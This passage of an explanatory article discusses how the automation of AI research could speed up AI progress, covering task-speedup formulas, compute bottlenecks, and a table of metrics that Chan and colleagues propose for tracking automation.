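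For the invented job, the formula reduces the speedup of 2.5 to 1.7 and the speedup of 3.9 to 2.1, so a large disagreement about how tasks combine makes a fairly small difference to estimates of overall progress. If research needed labor and computing power in strictly fixed proportions, making researchers faster would not speed up progress without more chips. Chan and colleagues cite work on both sides of the debate over whether labor can substitute for computing power, including a paper that treats the two as complements in frontier experiments.

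A shortage of chips slows the effect of automation but doesn't stop progress. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which under this formula multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 a year even if researchers get no faster. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labor to move toward research that needs fewer experiments.

The chip shortage also makes it more valuable to choose experiments well, a skill that most benchmarks barely test. If the best model's 2.3-fold efficiency on TasteVal carried over to a company's real experiments, it would have the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips, and the formula would give about 1.5 times the progress.

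### Measurements that could settle the disagreement

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Eight are directly relevant to these arguments. The last column shows how feasible they consider each one.

| Metric | What it would help to show | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Task weights, and whether people are shifting to deciding and checking | Moderate |
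| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the main choices | Low to moderate |
| AI, people and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether agents still benefit from human help | Moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work | How much of the extra output is usable | Low to moderate |
| Staff reports of speedups by task | Which tasks have sped up least | High |
| Improvements in compute efficiency | Whether automation leads to faster progress | Moderate to high |
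| How companies divide their computing power | Whether more of it goes to research agents | Moderate to high |
| Computing's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor | High |

The other six are scores on AI research benchmarks, the number and performance of researchers, lists of what AI may do without approval, and three measures of whether AI systems misbehave and whether companies would notice.

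Records of the share of time researchers spend on each activity would be the most useful for forecasting. Software could produce them by classifying what is on researchers' screens. At Anthropic, such records would help show which row of Kwa's table is right. The rows give almost the same uplift today but differ in how far it could rise. Faster coding alone can never raise uplift above 4 if researchers now spend 17% of their time coding, but there is no such limit if they still spend half their time on it.

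Screen records miss decisions that people make away from their computers, and working hours can shift because a company's priorities change. A survey at each major decision could fill part of the gap by asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted. Chan and colleagues expect companies to consider the answers highly sensitive, and researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

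Headcount is easier to measure but harder to interpret, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them. A company could therefore keep hiring until shortly before it automated the last bottleneck. Most of the 14 metrics also record automation that has already happened. For earlier warning, Chan and colleagues recommend more tests of work other than software engineering, such as generating research ideas and choosing among them.
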